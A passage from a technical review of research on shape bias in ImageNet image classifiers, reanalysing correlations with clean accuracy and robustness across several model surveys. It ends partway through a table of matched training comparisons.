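Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison of shape bias with clean accuracy on 624 models trained on ImageNet, including CNNs and vision transformers. The models' top-1 accuracy ranged from about 60% to 90% and their shape bias from about 10% to 60%. The Pearson correlation between clean accuracy and shape bias was 0.45, which means that a linear relationship with one accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the other (0.45² = 0.20). The great majority of models with a shape bias above 40% had a clean accuracy above 80%.

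The strength of the relation varied widely between families of similar networks. Among ResNeXt models, CNNs that resemble ResNets but process their channels in separate groups, the correlation was 0.78. Among models with the original vision transformer (ViT) design, it was 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

The ViT correlation of 0.22, with its reported p-value of 0.22, implies a family of about 33 models. With that many models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly -0.13 to 0.52, and it includes the overall value of 0.45. The ViT result therefore does not show that shape bias and accuracy are unrelated in transformers, although the relation is very probably weaker than in ResNeXt.

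Oliveira and colleagues also looked for shape and texture information in the layer just before each network's output, using a method similar to one Islam and colleagues had earlier applied to a few networks. The method uses pairs of images that share a shape but differ in texture, and pairs that share a texture but differ in shape. If a neuron's responses to the two images in a same-shape pair correlate strongly over many pairs, the neuron carries information about shape. Oliveira and colleagues averaged these correlations over all neurons, separately for shape and texture.

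They then converted the averages into shares of the layer with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. They gave a third category, for all other information, a fixed correlation of 1. If the average correlations were 0.2 for shape and 0.3 for texture, the shares would be 23% for shape, 26% for texture and 51% for everything else. The final measure is the shape share divided by the sum of the shape and texture shares, which is 0.48 in this example.

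This internal measure had a correlation of 0.57 with clean accuracy and 0.66 with the ordinary shape bias. Because the two shape measures use different images, the second correlation is some evidence that the cue-conflict score reflects more than the peculiarities of its 1,200 pictures. The shape and texture shares had a correlation of -0.91 with each other, which Oliveira and colleagues interpret as competition between the two kinds of information. However, much of this correlation is arithmetic, because the three shares must add up to 100% and the third stayed between about 50% and 55% in all the models, so a larger shape share nearly always meant a smaller texture share.

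The model with the highest clean accuracy, a Noisy Student network, also had the highest shape bias, above 60%. Oliveira and colleagues present this as evidence that optimising for accuracy leads to shape bias without special measures, and they expect models to become more like people as they become more accurate. But Noisy Student networks learned from hundreds of millions of additional images. In the 2021 survey, a Noisy Student network had the highest OOD accuracy too, so high clean accuracy, high shape bias and high OOD accuracy all occur together with unusually large amounts of training data.

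Oliveira and colleagues did not measure OOD accuracy. They say the effect of shape bias on OOD generalization and adversarial robustness remains unclear, and they leave both to future work. The correlation of 0.45 estimates how closely shape bias follows clean accuracy, the main confounder, but it is not evidence that shape bias predicts robustness.

### Nine measures on 326 models

Hesse and colleagues scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures, including clean accuracy, shape bias, the number of parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers) and three kinds of robustness. Adversarial robustness is accuracy after two standard attacks, corruption robustness is accuracy on ImageNet-C, and OOD robustness combines results on five other test sets. Each robustness score is divided by clean accuracy.

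The other three measures are calibration error, class balance and object focus. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Class balance is higher when accuracy and confidence vary less between classes. Object focus is higher when a model loses less accuracy on images whose backgrounds have been replaced with ones from other classes.

Hesse and colleagues published the rank correlations between all nine measures but did not calculate partial correlations. The last column of the table gives partial correlations calculated from the published values alone.

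| Measure | Rank correlation with shape bias | Rank correlation with clean accuracy | Partial correlation with shape bias, given clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.26 | 1 | not applicable |
| OOD robustness | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Class balance | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Object focus | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
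| Calibration error | 0.24 | -0.12 | 0.28 |
| Number of parameters | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

At first sight, these results appear to support the hypothesis strongly. Models with more shape bias keep more of their accuracy on corrupted and OOD images, and clean accuracy explains almost none of this relation. The weak correlation between shape bias and adversarial robustness nearly disappears after adjusting for clean accuracy. Adjusting for both clean accuracy and the number of parameters leaves a correlation of about 0.50 between shape bias and OOD robustness, so model size explains only part of that relation.

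Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between shape bias and clean accuracy, lower than the 0.45 that Oliveira and colleagues found. The two studies use different kinds of correlation, but the choice of models probably matters more. Hesse and colleagues included two groups of models that lower the correlation. The adversarially trained networks have a shape bias of 0.64 to 0.77, beyond the range of the earlier collection, and most have below-average clean accuracy. The many vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, as CLIP does, combine high shape bias with modest clean accuracy on ImageNet.

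Hesse and colleagues give an example of this dependence on the collection. Other researchers had reported that adversarially robust models are also more robust to OOD images. Hesse and colleagues reproduced that result with a similar selection of models, where the correlation was 0.69. Across all 326 models, it was -0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

Hesse and colleagues also recalculated the correlation matrix separately for CNNs and transformers, and within each group for models trained on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of 14 million images. Clean accuracy and shape bias were strongly correlated among CNNs but only weakly among transformers, in line with the contrast between ResNeXt and ViT. They describe the CNN and transformer matrices as similar overall to the combined one, and the exceptions they discuss do not involve the positive relation between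 shape bias and OOD robustness. Differences between the two architectures are therefore unlikely to fully explain that relation, though models within each group still differ in training.

In their discussion, Hesse and colleagues write that increasing shape bias "improves" adversarial robustness, accuracy and OOD robustness, citing earlier work. Their matrix shows only that these properties are correlated. Corruption robustness and class balance also correlate more strongly with OOD robustness (0.80 and 0.76) than shape bias does (0.62), and adjusting for class balance alone lowers the correlation for shape bias to 0.38. Class balance is unlikely to cause robustness to sketches, so its high correlation suggests that some other property, such as the kind of training, influences all of these measures.

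### What the OOD score contains

The result also depends on which images count as OOD. Hesse and colleagues use ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet, edge drawings and silhouettes. The last three come from the 2018 paper that introduced the cue-conflict test. If a₁ to a₅ are a model's accuracies on the five sets, its score is

OOD robustness = (a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄ × a₅)^(1/5) / clean accuracy

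The numerator is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when any one accuracy is low. A model with 80% on four sets and 10% on the fifth has an ordinary average of 66% but a geometric mean of 53%. High accuracy on renditions therefore can't make up for very low accuracy on silhouettes.

None of the five sets consists of ordinary photographs with intact texture, so some positive correlation with shape bias is almost guaranteed. The correlation still shows that the cue-conflict score predicts performance on other images that require shape recognition. It is not evidence that shape bias helps with newly collected photographs, because Hesse and colleagues included neither ImageNet-V2 nor ImageNet-A.

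Dividing by clean accuracy causes a second problem. For four of the five sets, the 2021 survey used versions with only 16 possible answers, and Hesse and colleagues took at least the sketches and the stylized images from that survey. Clean accuracy comes from the full task with 1,000 answers. The ratio can therefore exceed 1, as it does for most vision-language models, so it is not the share of accuracy a model keeps on unfamiliar images. One version of CLIP, for example, has a clean accuracy of 63% and an OOD robustness of 1.12. The ratio is also biased toward models with low clean accuracy. It is slightly higher for adversarially trained versions of standard networks than for the standard networks themselves (0.63 versus 0.60), although their average accuracy on the five sets is lower (about 47% versus 49%).

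The corruption result is harder to dismiss because the images in ImageNet-C keep some of their texture. Corruption robustness has almost the same correlation with shape bias, 0.61, and nearly all of it remains after adjusting for clean accuracy. The original argument that texture is fragile was also about this kind of damage. If the scores are sound, this is the best evidence in the matrix for the hypothesis.

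Some of the scores look doubtful, however. In Hesse and colleagues' 2025 per-model table, a standard ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, while many networks with higher clean accuracy keep less than 10%. One of these, a ResNet-50 trained on about a billion images, keeps only 8% and also does worse than the standard network on the OOD score. It appears to be the same network that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2021, when it was 11.8 points more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on shifted images.

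A reversal this large is surprising, even though the test sets differ and a network could be good at one kind of shift and poor at another. The table also lists corruption scores of 0.45 for a CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.04 for a CLIP ResNet-101, although the two models have similar designs. Such scores could occur if the test images were not prepared the way certain networks require, though nothing published by Hesse and colleagues confirms this. Many of the affected networks have below-average shape bias, so if their scores are wrong, the errors inflate the correlations of 0.61 and 0.62.

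Shape bias figures vary between studies. Hesse and colleagues list 0.26 for AlexNet, 0.25 for GoogLeNet and 0.11 for VGG-16, which is 0.06 to 0.17 lower than in the 2018 paper, while ResNet-50 has 0.22 in both. The studies may have used different trained copies of the networks. Differences of this size can move a model a long way in the ranking, because the standard deviation of shape bias in the 2025 collection is only 0.08 when the lowest and highest tenth of models are left out.

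### Which models produce the correlation

Two large groups with extreme values in the collection of Hesse and colleagues could produce much of the correlation by themselves. At the high end, the vision-language models have an average shape bias of 0.56 and an average OOD robustness of 1.00. At the low end are 57 networks, 17% of the collection, trained under the newer recipe described earlier (19 architectures, each trained for three different lengths of time). Their average shape bias is between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the length of training, and their average OOD robustness is about 0.3.

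If shape bias itself made models robust, the relation should also appear inside these groups. Among the 25 vision-language models in the per-model table, shape bias ranges from 0.20 to 0.69, a wider range than in most other groups, but its rank correlation with OOD robustness is about -0.02. Three small MobileCLIP models strongly affect this figure. They have some of the highest shape biases and the lowest OOD scores, and their corruption scores are also far below that of a larger MobileCLIP model. Without these three, the correlation is 0.30, still below the roughly 0.42 needed for significance with 22 models.

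The result also depends on dividing by clean accuracy. Multiplying each model's OOD robustness by its clean accuracy gives its average accuracy on the five sets, which has a rank correlation of 0.32 with shape bias across all 25 models. There may be a modest positive relation within the group, but it is much weaker than the figure of 0.62 for the whole collection suggests.

The adversarially trained networks have the highest shape biases in the collection, but their OOD robustness varies widely. The one with the highest shape bias, a vision transformer at 0.77, has an OOD robustness of 0.50, the same as the standard ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 0.22. Other adversarially trained networks with a shape bias of about 0.73 have OOD robustness from 0.49 to 0.86.

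The BagNets, which can combine evidence only within small patches, are at the bottom of the scale. Three of them have shape biases of 0.03 to 0.05 and OOD scores of 0.25 to 0.31. The causal argument is more convincing for these networks because their design prevents them from using an object's overall shape. Their results show that a classifier with almost no access to shape does badly on images without texture, but not whether more shape bias helps a network that can already use shape.

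### Adjusting for clean accuracy

None of the three large surveys reports a partial correlation between shape bias and OOD accuracy, or compares shape bias with effective robustness. The 0.58 in the table above is a partial correlation, but it involves a ratio with clean accuracy in its denominator. A better test would use accuracy on shifted images directly.

The published tables allow a small version of this test. Geirhos and colleagues list the average OOD accuracy of each of their 52 models, and Hesse and colleagues list the shape bias and clean accuracy of many of the same architectures. The two tables can be matched unambiguously for 22 of the 24 standard CNNs. The other two are versions of SqueezeNet, which Hesse and colleagues list only once. All 22 matched models are ordinary ImageNet networks, so differences in training data or method play little part.

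| Pair of measures, 22 standard CNNs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Shape bias and OOD accuracy | 0.52 |
| Shape bias and clean accuracy | 0.44 |
| Clean accuracy and OOD accuracy | 0.88 |
| Shape bias and OOD accuracy, given clean accuracy | 0.30 |

The raw correlation of 0.52 is statistically significant. After adjustment for clean accuracy it falls to 0.30, and with 22 networks the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.15 to 0.65, which is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. The figures also combine measurements from two laboratories, and the OOD average includes the cue-conflict set, which slightly favours shape-biased networks.

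Clean accuracy matters much more here than in the full collection of Hesse and colleagues, where its correlation with OOD robustness is only 0.35. This is partly because the 22 networks were trained in similar ways and so follow a common trend, and partly because the outcome is accuracy rather than a ratio. In a collection that mixes training methods, a single adjustment for clean accuracy removes little, because vision-language models and adversarially trained networks don't follow the same trend as standard networks.

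One could do the same calculation for all 326 models. Multiplying two columns in Hesse and colleagues' table gives each model's combined OOD accuracy. A line fitted to the standard networks alone would then give an estimate of effective robustness to compare with shape bias within each training group. Because the table gives only one combined OOD score per model, it does not show whether the relation comes from silhouettes and edge drawings or also holds for ImageNet-R. Testing this would require the five separate accuracies, along with results on photographs such as those in ImageNet-V2.

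## Comparisons with the architecture held fixed

The surveys compare networks that differ in design, size and training data as well as in shape bias. A cleaner comparison keeps the architecture the same and varies only the training, so that differences between architectures, such as CNNs and transformers, can't create or hide a trend.

Networks with the same architecture can differ in as little as the random seed, which sets their starting weights. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 15 copies of Inception, a CNN, that differed only in seed. Their measure of shape bias predates the cue-conflict test and compares shape with colour, not texture. The network sees a new object and two labelled objects, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, and gives the new object the label of the one it represents more similarly.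 Shape bias is the share of new objects labelled by shape. It averaged 0.63 on 50 sets of pictures from a child-development laboratory, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, and 0.96 on 30 sets of pictures from the web. Its correlation with classification accuracy was 0.15 (p = 0.29) on the laboratory pictures and -0.06 (p = 0.42) on the web pictures.

Neither correlation is significant, but this is weak evidence that shape bias and accuracy are unrelated, because all 15 networks had almost the same accuracy. More usefully, shape bias varied between networks with the same design, the same training data and almost the same accuracy. It also fluctuated within a single network during training, by up to three standard deviations. Some of the differences in shape bias between individual models in any collection may therefore be due to chance. The cue-conflict score seems steadier in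 at least one case. In Gavrikov and Keuper's 2024 tables, two ResNet-50s that different groups trained on ordinary ImageNet images both have a shape bias of 0.21.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Those tables come from the largest study of shape bias with a fixed architecture. Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 ResNet-50s and excluded variants with even small changes, such as a different activation function (the operation applied to each neuron's output). They chose ResNet-50 because researchers have tried unusually many training methods on it. They also excluded networks trained on outside data, since a large web collection might contain sketches or renditions like those in the test sets.

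The 48 networks fall into seven categories:

- one baseline, trained in the original way;
- 12 trained with augmentation, which alters the training images, for example by mixing in distorted copies;
- 15 adversarially trained, with perturbations of different sizes;
- 10 trained under newer recipes, which combine several improvements to the training procedure;
- six contrastive networks, which are self-supervised and learned to match different views of the same image;
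- three trained on Stylized-ImageNet, alone or with ordinary images;
- one whose convolution filters kept their random starting values.

Gavrikov and Keuper divided the tests into four groups and averaged each network's top-1 accuracy within each group. The in-distribution group contains the ImageNet validation set, the same images with corrected labels, and ImageNet-V2. The robustness group contains ImageNet-C, a second set with ten more corruptions, and ImageNet-A. The concepts group contains ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. The last group contains only one test, which measures accuracy on validation images under a weak adversarial attack. They ran every test on the same computers with the same image preparation.

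For each group they calculated the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy, then ran a permutation test, which shuffles the scores among the networks many times. They called a correlation significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced one as strong. The Gavrikov and Keuper conference poster gives the values, with every non-significant correlation set to zero ("n.s." in the table).

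| Group of tests | All 48 networks | 15 adversarially trained | 33 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | -0.76 | -0.98 | -0.60 |
| Robustness | -0.53 | -0.91 | n.s. |
| Concepts | n.s. | n.s. | 0.41 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.47 | n.s. | n.s. |

A non-significant correlation isn't necessarily close to zero. To be significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 with 33 networks and about 0.52 with 15.

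The most consistent result in these comparisons is that networks with more shape bias are less accurate on ordinary images. In the mixed collection of Oliveira and colleagues, by contrast, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary images was positive, at 0.45. The sign probably changes because different factors vary in each collection. A mixed collection contains networks of many sizes, often trained on different datasets, and larger networks and larger training sets can raise both accuracy and shape bias. When size and data are fixed, only the training method varies, and several methods that raise shape bias, such as adversarial training, lower accuracy on ordinary images.

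This negative relation also depends on a few categories. Adversarially trained networks and networks trained under the newer recipes are at opposite ends of it. The recipe networks have the highest clean accuracies in the collection, most of them close to 80%, and shape biases of only 0.13 to 0.21. Without these two categories, the rank correlation between shape bias and clean accuracy for the remaining 23 networks is -0.28 (recalculated from the published tables), which is not significant. The collection includes the contrastive method MoCo at three training lengths, and its shape bias rises slightly with clean accuracy, from 0.30 at 68.9% to 0.33 at 74.6%.

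### The inverted U under adversarial training

For adversarially trained networks, the poster reports no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy on the concepts tests, even though the two are related. In the Gavrikov and Keuper supplement, accuracy rises and then falls as shape bias increases, a pattern that a rank correlation does not capture. The table follows one series of networks. Perturbation size is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, in units of 1/255 of the full brightness range, and the network with size 0 had ordinary training.

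| Perturbation size | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8 | 40.9 | 35.8 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 24.7 | 65.1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 24.5 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 23.1 | 65.3 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 21.9 | 61.2 |
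| 8 | 0.72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 18.6 | 52.6 |

Accuracy on renditions is highest at a shape bias of 0.45, 5.2 points above the ordinary network, but is lower than the ordinary network's at 0.72. The gain on sketches is much smaller and disappears sooner, and accuracy on corrupted images falls at every step. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a balance of shape and texture, with a shape bias near 0.5, works best for renditions and for resisting attacks.

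Alternatively, stronger adversarial training may make networks better at recognising objects without their usual texture while steadily lowering their accuracy on all images, with the gain outweighing the loss only at first. This series cannot separate the two explanations, because networks with higher shape bias almost always have lower clean accuracy (the correlation is -0.98 for the in-distribution tests). Adjusting for clean accuracy would leave almost no variation in shape bias to study.

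These 15 networks also share their training settings apart from the type and size of the perturbation, so they amount to one experiment repeated with different perturbations. They make up almost a third of the collection and have nine of its 13 highest shape biases. Any correlation over all 48 networks therefore depends heavily on adversarial training.

### Separating the test sets

For the other 33 networks, the correlation of 0.41 between shape bias and the concepts score comes almost entirely from Stylized-ImageNet, one of three unlike tests averaged in that score. Calculating a rank correlation for each test from the accuracies in the supplement gives 0.62 for Stylized-ImageNet but only 0.15 for ImageNet-R and 0.08 for ImageNet-Sketch. (The same calculation on the average of the three reproduces the published 0.41.) The result therefore gives little support to the narrower hypothesis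 that shape bias helps on renditions and sketches. Stylized-ImageNet is also the least independent of the three tests, since two of the networks had trained on images of this kind and scored 91% on it, while the baseline scored 37%.

The raw correlations between shape bias and accuracy on renditions and sketches are near zero, but they don't account for clean accuracy, which in this group falls as shape bias rises. A network with a high shape bias therefore tends to start at a disadvantage on every test, and a correlation near zero could mean that something has compensated for it. Gavrikov and Keuper did not calculate partial correlations. The last column of the table gives them, calculated from the published values for the 33 networks without adversarial training using the formula given earlier.

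| Test set | Rank correlation with shape bias | Partial correlation, given clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | -0.61 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet-A | -0.65 | -0.27 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The change is largest for ImageNet-C. Shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.09. If they were linked only through clean accuracy, the correlation would be about -0.4, the product of clean accuracy's correlations with shape bias (-0.67) and with ImageNet-C accuracy (0.59). So among networks with the same clean accuracy, those with a higher shape bias tend to do much better on corrupted images.

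The pattern holds when adversarially trained networks are included. Across all 48 networks, the adjustment changes the correlation between shape bias and accuracy from -0.38 to 0.59 on ImageNet-C and from -0.01 to 0.75 on ImageNet-R. The pattern also holds among the 23 networks that are neither adversarially trained nor trained with the newer recipes. Their adjusted correlations are 0.80 on ImageNet-C and 0.85 on ImageNet-R, and their unadjusted correlation on ImageNet-R is 0.56. The networks trained with newer recipes obscure this trend because they combine low shape bias with high accuracy on nearly everything.

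The adjusted correlations also vary across kinds of test as the original argument about fragile texture would predict. They are high for the four test sets that damage, replace or remove texture. For ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, whose photographs keep their texture, they are not significant and have opposite signs. The robustness score averages ImageNet-A, on which texture-biased networks do best, with the two sets of corrupted images, on which shape-biased networks do better than their clean accuracy predicts.

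This is stronger evidence for a link between shape bias and effective robustness than Gavrikov and Keuper's summary suggests, but it does not show that shape bias causes the robustness. Most of the 12 augmentation methods in the collection were designed to make networks robust by altering the training images, often in ways that damage texture. As with stylized training, the higher shape bias could be a by-product of the augmentation.

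Individual networks show how weakly shape bias is related to accuracy on unfamiliar images. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two augmentation methods, has a shape bias of 0.52 and the highest accuracy of all 48 networks on ImageNet-C (59.5%), ImageNet-R (46.8%) and ImageNet-Sketch (32.6%), with almost the same clean accuracy as the baseline. A network trained on noisy images has a similar shape bias, 0.51, but scores only 44.4% on ImageNet-C and 20.0% on sketches, where the baseline scores 24.1%. Some of this difference reflects its clean accuracy, which is 8.9 points below the baseline's. A network trained with PixMix, which blends photographs with intricate patterns such as fractals, has a shape bias of 0.23, almost the same as the baseline's, but is 10.7 points more accurate than the baseline on ImageNet-C and 18 points more accurate on the second set of corruptions.

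The three networks trained on stylized images are especially relevant, because they are the ones behind the original hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues reported the shape bias of only one of them in 2018. The supplement fills in the other two:

| Training data | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (baseline) | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
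| Stylized-ImageNet | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Both together | 0.35 | 74.6 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 29.7 |
| Both together, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 0.20 | 76.7 | 43.6 | 38.9 | 26.9 |

The network with fine-tuning, which improved on the baseline in both clean accuracy and robustness, has the same shape bias as the baseline to within 0.01. The cue-conflict score therefore does not reflect whatever the network kept from its stylized training. The network trained on stylized images alone has a much higher shape bias than the network with mixed training (0.81 compared with 0.35), but it is less accurate on corrupted images and renditions, only 0.4 points more accurate on sketches, and 14 points less accurate on clean images.

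Adjusting for clean accuracy hides losses of this kind. Unadjusted accuracy matters most to someone who needs a classifier for damaged or unusual images, and a network with low shape bias can still score high. The Torchvision V2 network, trained with one of the newer recipes, has a shape bias of 0.17 and the highest clean accuracy in the collection, 80.3%. It scores 41.6% on ImageNet-R, above the 40.2% of the network with a shape bias of 0.81, and 16.7% on ImageNet-A, the best result of all 48 networks. Texture bias alone doesn't explain the ImageNet-A result, because the network with the lowest shape bias (0.13, trained with the TIMM A3 recipe) scores 10.4 points lower on that test.

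The results for the recipe networks also cast further doubt on the low corruption scores that Hesse and colleagues reported for many modern networks. The ResNet-50 trained with the TIMM A1 recipe keeps 64% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C here. Gavrikov and Keuper point out a possible source of error in earlier work. ImageNet-C images are already cropped to the size that networks expect, but some researchers resize and crop them again, which removes detail.

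Even the strongest adjusted correlations are less certain than their size suggests. Apart from the adversarially trained networks, only four of the 48 have a shape bias above 0.35, so the results give little evidence about the range between 0.35 and 0.81. Some networks are also near-copies, such as the three MoCo networks and two PixMix networks that differ only in length of training. Gavrikov and Keuper deliberately excluded networks trained on outside data, so the study can't show how shape bias relates to robustness when networks learn from larger datasets. They mention one ResNet-50 pretrained on 100 million web photographs, which performed better than the baseline but had the same shape bias of 0.21.

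### Vision transformers

Because a result for one CNN may not hold for other designs, the supplement repeats the analysis on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. The networks come from five sources that used different training methods, including strong augmentation, self-supervised learning and an optimizer designed to find more stable solutions. Unlike most vision transformers, all were trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

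Gavrikov and Keuper describe the results as in line with those for ResNet-50, but they judge this from scatter plots and report no correlations. The agreement makes it less likely that the weak raw relation is specific to ResNet-50, but it cannot show whether the adjusted relation also holds for transformers. Oliveira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between shape bias and clean accuracy among ViT models, but this is not a direct check because models in the same family can still differ in size.

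### Other predictors in the same study

If shape bias predicts little before adjustment, another property might predict more. Gavrikov and Keuper tested three more measures, all related to spatial frequency, on the same 48 networks. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail and sharp edges.

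Low-frequency bias is the accuracy on images that keep only the lowest frequencies, divided by clean accuracy and averaged over four cutoffs (10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum). High-frequency bias uses images with the same shares of the lowest frequencies removed. These images look to people like faint outlines on a grey background.

The third measure, the critical band, is the range of frequencies in which added noise most disrupts recognition. Subramanian and colleagues first used it to compare people with networks in 2023. The experimenter adds noise at one frequency at a time to grey, low-contrast images, records where accuracy drops below a threshold, and fits a bell-shaped curve to the result. The curve's three properties are its width (bandwidth), centre frequency, and height (peak-noise sensitivity). People recognise objects with a band about one octave wide, meaning its highest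 frequency is double its lowest, while networks have much wider bands.

The table gives the rank correlations from the Gavrikov and Keuper poster. Each cell shows the value for all 48 networks, followed by the value for the 33 without adversarial training.

| Predictor | In-distribution | Robustness | Concepts | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | -0.76 / -0.60 | -0.53 / n.s. | n.s. / 0.41 | 0.47 / n.s. |
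| Low-frequency bias | n.s. / n.s. | n.s. / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.53 |
| High-frequency bias | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.59 | -0.40 / 0.53 |
| Critical bandwidth | -0.72 / -0.57 | -0.76 / -0.54 | -0.31 / n.s. | 0.49 / n.s. |
| Critical centre frequency | n.s. / n.s. | n.s. / n.s. | n.s. / n.s. | n.s. / n.s. |
| Peak-noise sensitivity | 0.30 / n.s. | n.s. / n.s. | n.s. / -0.38 | -0.43 / -0.39 |

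High-frequency bias predicts results on the robustness and concepts tests better than shape bias does in both columns. This surprised Gavrikov and Keuper, because earlier work had blamed poor robustness on reliance on fine detail, and some researchers had tried to remove that reliance through training. However, the relation is less regular than the rank correlation suggests. Most networks recognise almost nothing from high frequencies alone, and the best recognises 9% of the images on average. Accuracy on the tests rises as networks begin to use high frequencies, then levels off or falls. Among adversarially trained networks, which make almost no use of high frequencies, the relation with concepts results is not significant.

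For the 33 other networks, low-frequency bias is the more interesting alternative to shape bias. It has no significant correlation with their in-distribution accuracy, so that accuracy is unlikely to explain its correlations of 0.48 with robustness and 0.61 with concepts. It also correlates with shape bias (0.66 across all 48 networks), which makes sense because an object's overall shape survives when fine detail is gone. But the two measures can diverge sharply. The network trained only on stylized images has a much higher shape bias than the baseline (0.81 versus 0.21) but a lower low-frequency bias (0.56 versus 0.63).

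Critical bandwidth correlates strongly with in-distribution accuracy and robustness, but the correlations depend partly on the measurement procedure. Gavrikov and Keuper used all 50,000 validation images, scored the networks on all 1,000 classes, and corrected for adversarially trained networks' poor performance on low-contrast images. When they followed the original procedure, which uses about 30 random images per condition and 16 broad classes, they found no reasonable correlation except among adversarially trained networks.

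No measure predicts accuracy in all four groups for every kind of network. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that no single bias can explain generalization, although they allow that some of these properties may be necessary for it or useful in combination. None of the published correlations adjusts for clean accuracy, so the other measures are open to the same reservation as shape bias. A fair comparison would use adjusted figures, but nobody has published them for the critical band or the frequency biases.

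### Texture-like shortcuts and renditions

Gavrikov and Keuper suspected that networks benefit from high frequencies partly through frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough to identify a class. The mesh of a window screen, for example, is a regular pattern concentrated in a few frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) developed a way to search for such shortcuts in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their work helps explain why relying on texture improves accuracy on some shifted images and lowers it on others.

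The search has six stages. Each stage samples many random combinations of frequencies, removes all other frequencies from a set of training images, and measures how well the network still recognises each class. The most useful combinations go to the next stage, which divides them more finely. The last stage leaves about 5% of the spectrum for each class. If the network still recognises more than a chosen share of a class's images from these frequencies alone, Wang and colleagues count that class as a shortcut class. They ran the search on ResNet18, ResNet50, a vision transformer, and CCT, which combines convolution with a transformer.

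The clearest shortcut was for the class "window screen". ResNet18 recognised 66% of the complete images but 94% of the images reduced to the selected frequencies, so the other frequencies lowered its accuracy. Shortcuts this strong are rare. Counting only classes where the model recognised at least half the images from the selected frequencies alone, ResNet50 had 33 shortcut classes out of 1,000 and CCT had 142.

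The networks were generally more accurate on shortcut classes than on other classes on the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C, all of which largely preserve texture. The two kinds of class had similar accuracy on sketches, and the shortcut classes did worse on renditions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the missing texture, since most of the shortcuts they found correspond to texture patterns, which a cartoon or a toy may lack.

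Shortcut classes may be easier to recognise, which would explain their higher accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs even if the shortcut gave no benefit. The reversal on renditions is better evidence that the shortcut matters, because easier classes should keep their advantage there. But the reversal depends on how many frequencies the search keeps. When it kept about 22%, the networks were slightly more accurate on shortcut classes than on others even for renditions and sketches, although their accuracy on shortcut classes still dropped more relative to ordinary photographs.

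Wang and colleagues call frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias, but they did not measure shape bias on the cue-conflict images or train networks with the shortcuts removed. Their results also don't show that shortcuts keep a network from using other cues. CCT and ResNet50 have nearly equal clean accuracy (80.6% and 80.1%), and CCT has far more shortcut classes, yet it is 8.9 points more accurate on ImageNet-C. It appears to use the shortcuts alongside other information. A shape bias score can't show this, because it measures only which cue a network favors when shape and texture conflict.

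## Matched comparisons of training data and training method

Gavrikov and Keuper studied one architecture and excluded every network trained on outside data. A matched comparison relaxes both limits. Researchers take two differently trained versions of each of many architectures and compare the averages of the two groups. Because the groups contain the same or nearly the same architectures, differences between designs largely cancel out. If shape bias drives OOD accuracy, a training change that raises shape bias a lot should raise that accuracy more than one that barely affects shape bias.

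### Seven changes in training

Hesse and colleagues formed such pairs from their collection of 326 models. For each comparison, they kept only architectures available in both versions, allowing minor modifications. The ImageNet-21k partner of the ordinary ResNet-50, for example, is BiTM-ResNet50x1, a lightly modified ResNet-50. When an architecture has several versions of the new kind, the average counts its ordinary version once for each. The number of pairs therefore overstates the number of independent comparisons. In the comparison with adversarial training, the 11 ordinary models are only nine different networks, because ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L (two sizes of one CNN) each appear twice.

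Each cell in the table gives the average for the ordinary versions, then the average for the changed versions. OOD robustness is again the ratio of combined accuracy on the five OOD test sets to clean accuracy. The last column gives an estimate of the combined OOD accuracy, which is the average ratio multiplied by the average clean accuracy.

| Change in training | Pairs | Shape bias | OOD robustness | Clean accuracy | OOD accuracy (%, estimated) |
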